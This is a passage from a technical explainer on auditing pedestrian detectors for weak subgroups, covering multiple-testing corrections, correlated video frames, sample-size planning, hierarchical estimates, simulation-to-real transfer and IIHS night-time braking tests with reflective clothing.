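| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| YOLOX | 5.2% | 3.8% | 0.11 | 0.031 |

Bonferroni applies the strictest limit, 0.006, to all eight tests and flags only RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Benjamini–Hochberg also flags Cascade R-CNN. All three missed people with lighter skin more often. The outcome also depends on which tests the correction covers. Li and colleagues tested the same detectors for differences by sex and age. Including all 24 tests lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.002, which leaves only RetinaNet's skin-tone gap flagged.

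Slices usually share members, so their p-values are not independent. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that the procedure still works in large samples when each result is a hit or a miss. The proof assumes that developers know the rate they are comparing against, but they usually have to estimate it from the same data. Cherian and Candès expect this to make little difference, and the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit in their tests on census data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure to flag groups.

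If no slice is really weak, every flag is a false alarm. As *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes, the false discovery rate then equals the chance of flagging at least one slice. Controlling this rate is therefore less strict than Bonferroni mainly when several slices are really weak.

Chung and colleagues use α-investing instead, because their program tests slices one after another and may stop early. The method starts with a budget of permitted error, which each test reduces and each discovery increases.

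### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Searching also exaggerates the size of a weakness. If 162 independent slices of 40 people all have a true miss rate of 10%, the worst of them will have almost 10 misses on average, a miss rate of about 24%. On new images, its miss rate would fall back to around 10%. Even when the worst slice has a real weakness, its measured miss rate is usually too high, because it ranked worst partly through bad luck. The interval of 14% to 40% doesn't allow for this, since the formula is meant for slices that weren't picked for their high miss rate.

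The standard remedy is to search one half of the data and test the best candidate slices on the other half. Cherian and Candès recommend this for very large collections of slices, and *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually, does it routinely. *SubROC* compares each candidate with 1,000 random groups of the same size from the second half. For a pedestrian detector, a program would count how many of these random groups contained at least as many misses as the slice. With 1,000 draws, the smallest meaningful p-value is about 0.001, so a limit of 0.0003 would require more draws.

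*SubROC* then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg but works no matter how the slices overlap. For 162 slices, it would make every limit 5.7 times smaller. But after a split, it only has to cover the candidates that reach the second half.

Splitting the data would leave only about 20 children at night in each half. If the search produced five candidates, the Bonferroni limit for the second half would be 0.01, and the detector would have to miss seven of the 20 to meet it. With a true miss rate of 25%, this would happen about 21% of the time, hardly more often than the 18% for Bonferroni on the full data. But the split gives a fairer estimate of the miss rate. If developers can collect new images, they would do better to search the whole test set and then gather more pedestrians for the few top-ranked slices.

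### Repeated frames of the same person

Driving datasets often come from video. If a detector misses a child in one frame, it will probably miss the same child a fraction of a second later. Suppose the 40 children appear in ten frames each, which gives 400 boxes. Statisticians estimate how much independent information these contain with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where *n* is the number of boxes and *k* the number of frames per person. The correlation ρ describes how similar the results for one person are. It is 1 if the detector always finds or always misses a given person, and 0 if one frame reveals nothing about the next. With ρ = 0.5, the 400 boxes are worth 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73 independent ones.

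If the detector misses 100 of the 400 boxes, an analyst who ignores the repetition gets an interval of 21% to 29%. Treating the 400 boxes as 73 independent ones gives 16% to 36%. More frames of the same people hardly narrow the interval, because with ρ = 0.5 each person can never count as more than two independent boxes. The value 0.5 is only an example, and developers have to estimate ρ from their own data.

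Resampling gives a range for the miss rate without the formula. A program draws 40 children at random from the 40 in the slice, allowing repeats, and keeps all the frames of each child it draws. It calculates the miss rate on those frames, repeats both steps several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Cherian and Candès use a similar technique, the bootstrap, but they resample single examples and assume that these are independent. For video, the program should draw whole people instead.

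Different people in one sequence also share the same light, weather and street. If 20 of the children belong to a single school group, one badly lit crossing could account for most of the misses. The program should then draw whole sequences, although this is unreliable with only three or four. When the data is split, each sequence should also stay in one half, because if the same child appears in both, the second half is not a fully independent check on the first.

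### How many pedestrians a comparison needs

Developers can calculate in advance how many people they need. To compare two equally large groups with true miss rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. For miss rates of 20% and 10%, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200. The last column below is Bonferroni-corrected for 162 tests.

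| True miss rates | People per group, one planned test | People per group, 162 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 | 150 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 500 |
| 15% and 10% | 680 | 1,700 |
| 12% and 10% | 3,800 | 9,700 |

If the comparison group is everyone else in a large dataset, its miss rate is already well known, and the slice needs only about 100 people to detect a miss rate of 20%. All these figures assume independent pedestrians. With ten frames per person and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between frames of the same person, it takes about 1,100 boxes of 110 people to provide as much information as 200 independent pedestrians.

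Combinations of attributes soon become smaller than this. In the example of 10,000 pedestrians, 2% are children, 20% of people appear at night, a quarter are heavily hidden and half wear dark clothes. If these properties are unrelated, the numbers are:

| Slice | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Children | 200 |
| Children at night | 40 |
| Heavily hidden children at night | 10 |
| Heavily hidden children in dark clothes at night | 5 |

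To get 200 children of the last kind, developers would need a dataset of 400,000 pedestrians. Groups defined by common attributes shrink almost as quickly as attributes are combined. If each attribute has four equally common levels, a combination of two contains 625 of the 10,000 people, three about 156, and four about 39. Collecting images of the rare group directly is therefore more practical than enlarging the whole dataset.

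### Borrowing information from related slices

A hierarchical model is useful when no more images are available. It assumes that the true miss rates of different slices are related, so it moves uncertain estimates towards the others. In the simplest version, every slice gets *s* imaginary pedestrians whom the detector misses at the overall rate *r*:

estimate = (misses + s · r) / (pedestrians + s)

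The analyst calculates *s* from the data. It is large if the slices differ by little more than chance would produce. With s = 40 and r = 10%, three slices with the same observed miss rate get quite different estimates:

| Misses | Observed miss rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 11.4% |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 250 of 1,000 | 25% | 24.4% |

This also reduces the exaggeration that a search causes. More elaborate models move each slice's estimate towards those of similar slices instead of the overall average. For example, the estimate for "children at night" would move towards those for "children by day" and "adults at night".

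In *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, Piratla, Chakrabarti and Sarawagi (2021) model the accuracy of each attribute combination as a probability distribution. They use Gaussian processes, a standard method for fitting smooth surfaces, so that similar combinations get similar distributions. Combinations with fewer than five examples also use results from their three nearest neighbours.

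Piratla and colleagues tested it on four image classifiers. Two identify animals against different backgrounds, with 320 combinations of animal and background. The other two classify faces as male or female, with 4,096 combinations of twelve attributes such as youth and glasses. They gave each method 2,000 labelled images, fewer than one for every two face combinations, and compared its estimates with accuracies calculated from a much larger pool. The table shows the mean squared error over all combinations, and then over the 50 combinations with the lowest true accuracy.

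| Classifier | Same accuracy for all | Separate estimates | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, smaller training set | 5.4 / 15.0 | 7.0 / 15.6 | 4.7 / 10.4 |
| Animals, larger training set | 3.2 / 9.4 | 4.3 / 10.0 | 2.8 / 5.7 |
| Faces, trained on IMDB-Wiki | 1.2 / 8.2 | 1.6 / 8.4 | 1.4 / 3.9 |
| Faces, trained on CelebA | 5.2 / 35.9 | 4.7 / 30.3 | 4.3 / 23.3 |

For three of the four classifiers, estimating accuracy separately for each combination produced larger errors than using the overall accuracy for all of them. A table of raw miss rates for tiny slices can therefore be more misleading than no table. The full model's error was 9 to 35% lower than that of the separate estimates overall, and 23 to 54% lower on the worst combinations. These gains are substantial, but much smaller than the 80% average reduction that Piratla and colleagues report in their introduction.

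Piratla and colleagues did not test pedestrian detectors, so the gains there may differ. The assumption that similar slices have similar miss rates can also fail. If dark clothing causes misses only at night, the estimate for "dark clothing at night" will borrow from two groups that the detector handles well. With the simple formula, a slice of four people, all of whom the detector missed, gets an estimated miss rate of only 18%. Developers should therefore list the raw counts beside the estimates and look at the images in such slices individually.

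### Corrections in published pedestrian studies

Studies of pedestrian detectors rarely correct for the number of tests. Li and colleagues use a significance threshold of 0.05 and mention no correction when describing their statistics. Their main result would remain significant even after correcting for thousands of tests, because the smallest gap between children and adults, 12.7 points for CSP, is about six times its standard error. At night, YOLOX missed 14.5% of women and 10.0% of men. With at least 1,265 people in each group, the p-value is below 0.0005, low enough to remain significant after correcting for all 48 tests in the comparison of day and night. Li and colleagues also repeated every experiment ten times, but running the same detector on the same images again adds no evidence about other pedestrians.

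*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* reports p-values of 0.043 for age and 0.270 for sex. Correcting for just these two tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and the age result would no longer be significant. A bigger problem is that the test treats the 33 detection methods as independent observations, although they were all tested on the same 40 or so children.

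*Beyond Overall Accuracy* doesn't mention a correction either, but its sample of almost 195,000 pedestrians is so large that correcting for its roughly 700 tests would hardly change the conclusions.

Gannamaneni and colleagues rank slices by error rate and size, without a significance test or a confidence interval for the error rates. Their top slices in street and railway images contain 173 to 997 people, which would normally be enough to detect large gaps. However, their correction for wrong labels also magnifies random variation. For the "not blurry" slice in BDD100k, the estimated error rate of 12.6% has a 95% range of very roughly 5 to 20%. That range includes the overall average of 5.7%, so the slice may not be a weakness.

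Corrections for multiple comparisons are more established in some neighbouring fields. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), for example, applies the Bonferroni correction when it compares groups defined by skin type, age and gender.

### Significant gaps and dangerous ones

Because trivial gaps become statistically significant in very large datasets, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* also reports Cohen's h, a measure of effect size. Chung and colleagues flag a slice only if its gap is both significant and large enough by a similar measure, which divides the gap by the typical variation between individual results. For children at night, the effect size is about 0.4, between small and medium. It would be the same if the missed pedestrians were distant and walking away from the road, so it can't replace a judgement about danger.

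A safety team can instead decide how large a gap it will accept and test whether the true gap is larger. Cherian and Candès did this with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than five points above average. With the same tolerance, the team would test whether the true miss rate for children at night exceeds 15%. The p-value rises from 0.005 to 0.07, so there is strong evidence of a gap but not enough to establish that it is larger than five points.

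A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. At night, the detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed people with lighter skin an average of 3.2 percentage points more often than people with darker skin, a difference that was not significant. The reported percentages imply that this comparison included only 119 people with darker skin. For a single detector with these miss rates, the 95% range would extend from a miss rate 13 points higher for people with lighter skin to one 7 points higher for people with darker skin. The result is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for either group.

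To show that a slice is safe enough, developers need the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the acceptable miss rate. This is hard with 40 people, because even if the detector missed only two of them (5%), the true miss rate could be as high as 17%. Cherian and Candès call a positive finding a certificate and consider a false one worse than a false alarm, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate across all groups. In one of their simulations, the method certified 15% of the groups that deserved it with 100 examples and 71% with 1,600. Until developers have more images of children at night, a cautious approach to safety is to assume that the detector may miss up to 40% of these children.

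## Whether the weaknesses appear in real traffic

A weakness in rendered images matters to road users only if it also appears in photographs, persists on streets the detector was not trained on, and changes how a whole car behaves. Researchers have compared rendered and real images in some detail, but tests of whole cars cover far fewer pedestrian attributes.

### Rendered streets compared with CityPersons

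In the Volkswagen study of 21 attributes, Smajić also tested five of the six detectors on photographs. After training them on synthetic images, he trained them further on 2,700 CityPersons images and tested them on 500 others. He left out Keypoint R-CNN because CityPersons has no joint labels. Recall was 8 to 12 points lower than on the synthetic images, but the detectors ranked in the same order, from Mask R-CNN at 80.5% down to SSD300 at 55.8%.

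CityPersons doesn't record fog, wet ground or time of day, so only 14 attributes allow a comparison. Smajić judged from his graphs how severely each one affected detection:

| Attribute | Synthetic images | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | High | High |
| Boundary edge strength | High | High |
| Entropy | High | High |
| Box shape | High | High |
| Box height | Medium | High |
| Number of visible pixels | None | High |
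| Distance | Medium | Medium |
| Background edge strength | Medium | Medium |
| Crowdedness | Medium | None |
| Edge strength of the whole image | Low | Low |
| Brightness of the pedestrian | Low | None |
| Contrast, contrast to background, brightness of the whole image | None | None |

Ten of the 14 attributes have the same rating in both columns, and Spearman's rank correlation between the columns is about 0.68. The simulation was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what mattered in real images. How well the datasets agree also depends on the measure. When Bayzidi and colleagues compared correlation coefficients instead, they found noticeable differences between the datasets for edge strength and contrast to background, although each attribute has the same rating in both columns.

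The results agree most clearly for boundary edge strength. As in the simulation, recall on CityPersons dropped by about half for people whose outline hardly stood out from the background. A program calculates this attribute from the pixels in the same way for both datasets, so the agreement can't be due to the labels.

Occlusion also lowered recall in both, but the curves had different shapes. Recall dropped suddenly at certain levels on synthetic images but fell more or less in a straight line on CityPersons. This difference may come from the labels, because CityPersons doesn't record the share of body pixels that are hidden. Smajić estimated it with a formula that he fitted to about 3.3 million simulated pedestrians:

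occlusion = 0.114 + 0.719 · r + 0.199 · c + 0.00000351 · A − 0.00000908 · v

Here *r* is the share of pixel rows in the full-body box that contain no part of the person, *c* is the same share for columns, *A* is the area of the box in pixels and *v* is the number of visible pixels. For a fully visible person who covers 2,000 pixels of a 41 × 100 box and leaves no row or column empty, the formula gives an occlusion of 11%. If the person stands side-on and covers 1,500 pixels across only 25 of the 41 columns, it gives 19%.

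The occlusion estimates were off by an average of 9.6 percentage points on simulated pedestrians, and their error on real pedestrians is unknown. Errors of this size would make a sudden drop in recall look gradual. The finding that occlusion lowers recall in both datasets is therefore more reliable than the occlusion level at which recall appears to start falling.

In the simulation, recall was more than 30 points lower for very bright pedestrians, but brightness made no visible difference in CityPersons. The renderer may exaggerate sunlit clothing, but a 30-point drop could also easily have gone unnoticed if the 500 real test images contained fewer than about 20 people that bright. Crowdedness has the same problem, because the most crowded pedestrians appeared only in the synthetic images.

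Recall dipped for the closest people in the simulation, whereas in CityPersons the closest people were the easiest to find. A shortage of data is less likely to explain this difference, because distances were spread fairly evenly in both datasets. One possible reason is that the edge of the image cuts off many nearby people. Haedecke and colleagues found that this explained most of the supposedly critical misses they examined in the project's synthetic images.

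A false warning like this one wastes some of developers' time. A simulation that misses a real weakness is a worse problem, as happened with people who had few visible pixels. The detectors had no noticeable problem with them in the synthetic images but a severe one in CityPersons, where only FCOS performed fairly well.

The comparison is also flawed because all five detectors were trained on the synthetic images before training on CityPersons, so they may have carried some weaknesses over. Because each detector changed between the two tests, a difference in results could come from the extra training as well as from the images. Developers should run one unchanged detector on both kinds of image to find out how well a simulation predicts real weaknesses.

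### Measuring the domain gap

Sielemann and colleagues point out that conclusions about real-world performance become less reliable as the gap between synthetic and real images grows. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, describes a way to measure this gap that he developed with Oliver Grau at Intel:

1. Train one copy of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on real Cityscapes images and another on synthetic images.
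2. Run both on the same Cityscapes test images.
3. Score each image by its average IoU over eleven categories, such as road, car and person.
4. Sort each network's scores from lowest to highest, and average the differences between scores at the same position.

The result is the earth mover's distance. For *n* images with sorted scores *a* and *b*, it is

distance = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If the first network scores 60, 70 and 80 on three images and the second scores 30, 50 and 70, the distance is (30 + 20 + 10) / 3 = 20.

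Hagn and Grau then made the synthetic images look more like camera images. They added blur, coloured fringes and sensor noise, and adjusted the exposure so that the brightest 2% of pixels turned pure white. They first measured suitable settings in Cityscapes images, then used a program to adjust them and reduce the distance further.

| Training images | Distance | IoU, all categories | IoU, people |
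|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no camera effects | 32.7 | 40.4% | 51.3% |
| Synthetic, measured settings | 29.8 | 44.7% | 59.2% |
| Synthetic, adjusted settings | 26.5 | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Cityscapes | – | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The distance also shrank by 3 to 6 points on four other collections of real driving images, so the benefit of the camera effects was not limited to Cityscapes. Further training or chance may account for much of the last drop, from 29.8 to 26.5, because most settings hardly changed during the adjustment (the noise level, for example, stayed at 3.0). Even with the camera effects, most of the gap remained.

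A small distance wouldn't guarantee that a simulation reveals the right weaknesses. The method sorts the scores, so the distance doesn't depend on which image each score belongs to. If one network scores 80 on a daytime image and 40 on a night image, and the other does the reverse, the distance between them is zero. The distance is also based on a segmentation network's performance across all eleven categories, so it is little help in finding which pedestrians a detector misses.

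### Factors that make a pedestrian hard to see

In later work, Hagn and Grau recorded each pedestrian's position and size in the image, distance, number of visible pixels, occlusion and contrast with the background. On rendered images, a detector trained on other rendered images missed more people as distance and occlusion increased, and fewer as size and contrast increased. Horizontal position had no clear effect.

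Smajić found no effect for his "contrast to background", but Hagn and Grau measured something else, the colour difference between the person and the background. That difference is much closer to what makes a dark coat hard to see against a dark wall.

Tests in simulation can't expose a detector's weakness on kinds of pedestrians that are never rendered, so they also used these factors to check what the simulation left out. They counted the CityPersons pedestrians whose combination of factors lay outside the range of the rendered ones. With one choice of boundary for that range, the count fell from 70 to 35 as they added more scenes.

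To see whether misses in the simulation could help a real detector, they collected the factors of all the simulated pedestrians that a detector had missed. They then gave each CityPersons pedestrian a training weight according to how closely it resembled this group:

weight = 1 / (1 + d)

Here *d* is the Mahalanobis distance from the average missed pedestrian, which accounts for how much the factors vary and how they vary together. A pedestrian at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one at a distance of 3 gets 0.25. A detector trained with these weights beat the best previous score on CityPersons, but most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the detector found only slightly more people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real and simulated detectors miss the same pedestrians.

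### From one real dataset to another

Photographs from different cities and cameras also differ from each other. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2021), Hasan, Liao and colleagues showed that specialised pedestrian detectors did much worse on datasets they had not trained on, while a general-purpose detector held up better. Such tests usually compare overall scores, which don't show whether the weak groups stay the same. In this invented example, a detector moves from its home dataset to two new ones, and all four slices are equally large:

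| Slice | Miss rate, home | Miss rate, new dataset A | Miss rate, new dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Dark clothing | 10% | 22% | 52% |
| Seated | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Mostly hidden | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Average | 19% | 32% | 32% |

Average performance drops by the same amount on datasets A and B. On dataset A, the slices keep the same order as on the home dataset, so developers can still trust their old list of weaknesses. On dataset B, people in dark clothing become the weakest slice, and the rank correlation with the home dataset falls from 1 to 0.4.

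Hagn trained one copy of the detector Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons and another on EuroCity Persons, then ran both on the same rendered images. To set aside people who were hard to see, he used a small neural network to predict from the factors above whether each pedestrian should be detectable. Misses among the "detectable" pedestrians suggested another cause, such as an unusual pose or clothes that were rare in training.

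Hagn counts 23 such weaknesses for the CityPersons version and 15 for the EuroCity version. Both versions missed a man in traditional Arab dress and had trouble with people kneeling or sitting, especially children. The EuroCity version missed the man more often, although it had fewer weaknesses overall. Intel's earlier detector, trained on synthetic images, had also missed people in Arab dress.

At least some groups therefore remain weak when the training data changes. But every test image came from the same generator, and each type of clothing appeared on only one or two figures. A badly modelled figure would be hard for all the detectors to detect, whatever their training data. Testing them on a few dozen street photographs of people in similar clothes would help rule this out.

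Some of the weaknesses also appear in studies with real test images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found the gap for hidden legs in detectors with and without training on CityPersons, and the first version of Li and colleagues' study found the gap for children on every dataset.

Findings about image quality seem to transfer less well between datasets. When Hagn added a little noise to test images, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes improved slightly, while one trained on A2D2, another set of real driving images, got worse. A likely reason is that the Cityscapes images already contain a similar amount of noise. Developers who change the camera should therefore repeat the tests for light, noise and blur, even if the list of difficult poses stays the same.

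### Reflective clothing on a test track

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested complete cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that also rates new cars. They used 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk at night while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side.

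The researchers varied the light at the crosswalk and the dummy's clothes. The brightest setting, 20 lux, is the level the US Federal Highway Administration recommends. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips like these help human drivers because they make a walking person's movements recognisable.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average percentage by which each car slowed with its low beams on. A figure of 100% means the car always stopped in time, and 40% means it hit the dummy at about 24 km/h.

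| Car | Light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
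| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, but the Subaru hit it only once in 53. The weak groups also differed between cars. The Honda never braked when the dummy wore the reflective jacket. The Mazda did better with the jacket than with black clothing on an unlit road but worse at 20 lux, so testing at only one of these light levels would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

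High beams helped both weaker cars. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the Honda's speed reduction rose from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%.

Kidd and Spivey made 167 runs for 78 combinations of car and test condition, or about two runs per combination. Each percentage in the table combines both crossing directions, so it represents only about four runs. Differences such as the Honda's 95% and 62% for white clothing could be due to chance. The result for reflective strips is much more reliable, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down for them in any run at any light level.

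The researchers suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a whole person. Road workers' clothing has similar strips, but on bright fluorescent material that might keep the outline visible. The study did not test such clothing.

The Honda's failures are more surprising because it had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night tests, where the dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using a standard dummy may encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly, and they want test organisations to vary the clothing. A fixed dummy has the same drawback as a test set with only a few human figures.

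The American motoring organisation AAA found a similar range of effects with the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing improved some systems' response at night, but in other cases the system failed to detect the pedestrian at all. The article also reports that the share of night-time collisions avoided in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. It presents this as proof that the technology is preventing many night-time crashes, but track results alone can't show that.

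### Between a missed frame and a collision

Track tests are indirect evidence about a camera detector, because other parts of the car can hide its weaknesses or add their own. Radar and lidar can detect a person the camera misses, but a second sensor doesn't guarantee that the car will brake. Two of the three IIHS cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that kept hitting the dummy had radar.

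When a car tracks people over time, the effect of a given miss rate depends on whether the detector keeps missing the same people. Suppose a detector misses 40% of the people in a slice in single images, and the car has half a second to notice someone. At 20 images per second, the detector gets ten chances. If its misses are independent from one image to the next, the chance of missing a person in all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If it always misses the same 40% of people, the chance is 40%. A test on unrelated single images gives 60% recall in both cases.

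Tracking can also make a weakness worse. To avoid braking for nothing, a car might brake only after detecting a person in five images in a row. If misses are random, a detector with 95% recall has a 77% chance of detecting the person in all of the first five images, while one with 60% recall has only an 8% chance. A car at 40 km/h travels more than five metres during each half-second of delay.

The braking program then has to decide whether the person is in danger. It may have the right position and still brake too late because it misjudges the person's speed. Readers of the IIHS table can't distinguish such an error from a missed detection. Carmakers could if they recorded the detector's output during each run. That record would show whether the Honda failed to detect the dummy in reflective strips or detected it and did not react.

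Makers design dummies to look like people to cameras and other sensors, but one adult dummy has only one build and one way of walking. The clothing study didn't include a child, a wheelchair user or anyone stepping out from behind a parked car. It shows that a change of clothes can stop a car from braking, but not how often this happens with real people.

### Crash records and exposure

Crash records avoid these problems because they concern real people on real roads. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 analysis by Cicchino, which found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. This fits the track results and the higher miss rates that Li and colleagues found in night images, but it doesn't show that the camera is the cause. Traffic also tends to move faster on unlit roads, which leaves less time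 to brake.

The 27% figure doesn't separate pedestrians by age, clothing or pose. Even if police noted the colour of every injured person's coat, the records would leave out everyone the car braked for in time. If 60% of the victims wore dark clothes, cars might miss dark clothes more often, or most people might simply wear them. To calculate a failure rate, researchers need to know how many pedestrians of each kind the cars encountered.

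Carmakers could collect these numbers from their fleets. Cars with lidar could also record people the lidar detected but the camera missed, as Cao and colleagues did with recorded scenes. Developers would then learn which groups their detectors handle poorly without waiting for collisions, but they would still overlook anyone both sensors missed.

The number of encounters also determines how much a weakness matters. For a slice *S*, the expected number of injuries is

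injuries(S) = N(S) · f(S) · h(S)

*N* is the number of encounters in which the car has to brake, *f* the share in which it fails to brake in time, and *h* the chance that such a failure injures the pedestrian. An invented fleet might have these figures for one year:

| Slice | Encounters | Failure rate | Failures | Injured after a failure | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
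| Dark clothing on unlit roads | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Wheelchair users by day | 200 | 20% | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Adults by day and people in dark clothing account for the same number of failures, although their failure rates differ by a factor of 20. The failures on unlit roads cause six times as many injuries because cars travel faster there and drivers also see less. A team that wants to prevent the most injuries should start with the failures on unlit roads.

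Wheelchair users add little to total injuries, but each faces a 2% risk of injury per encounter, 40 times the risk for an adult by day. If developers ranked weaknesses only by total injuries, they might never fix this weakness. They can avoid that by also setting a maximum failure rate for every group, however small.

A slice's share of a test set is a poor estimate of how often a detector would encounter it in real traffic. CityPersons contains no night images, yet nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey. The crash figure doesn't measure exposure either, since it also reflects speed and how well drivers can see.

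Exposure also varies by place. People wearing reflective strips are rare on most streets but common at roadworks. Traditional Arab dress is unusual in the cities where researchers recorded CityPersons but ordinary in others. A carmaker that sells the same detector in a new country has to reassess how much each weakness matters there.
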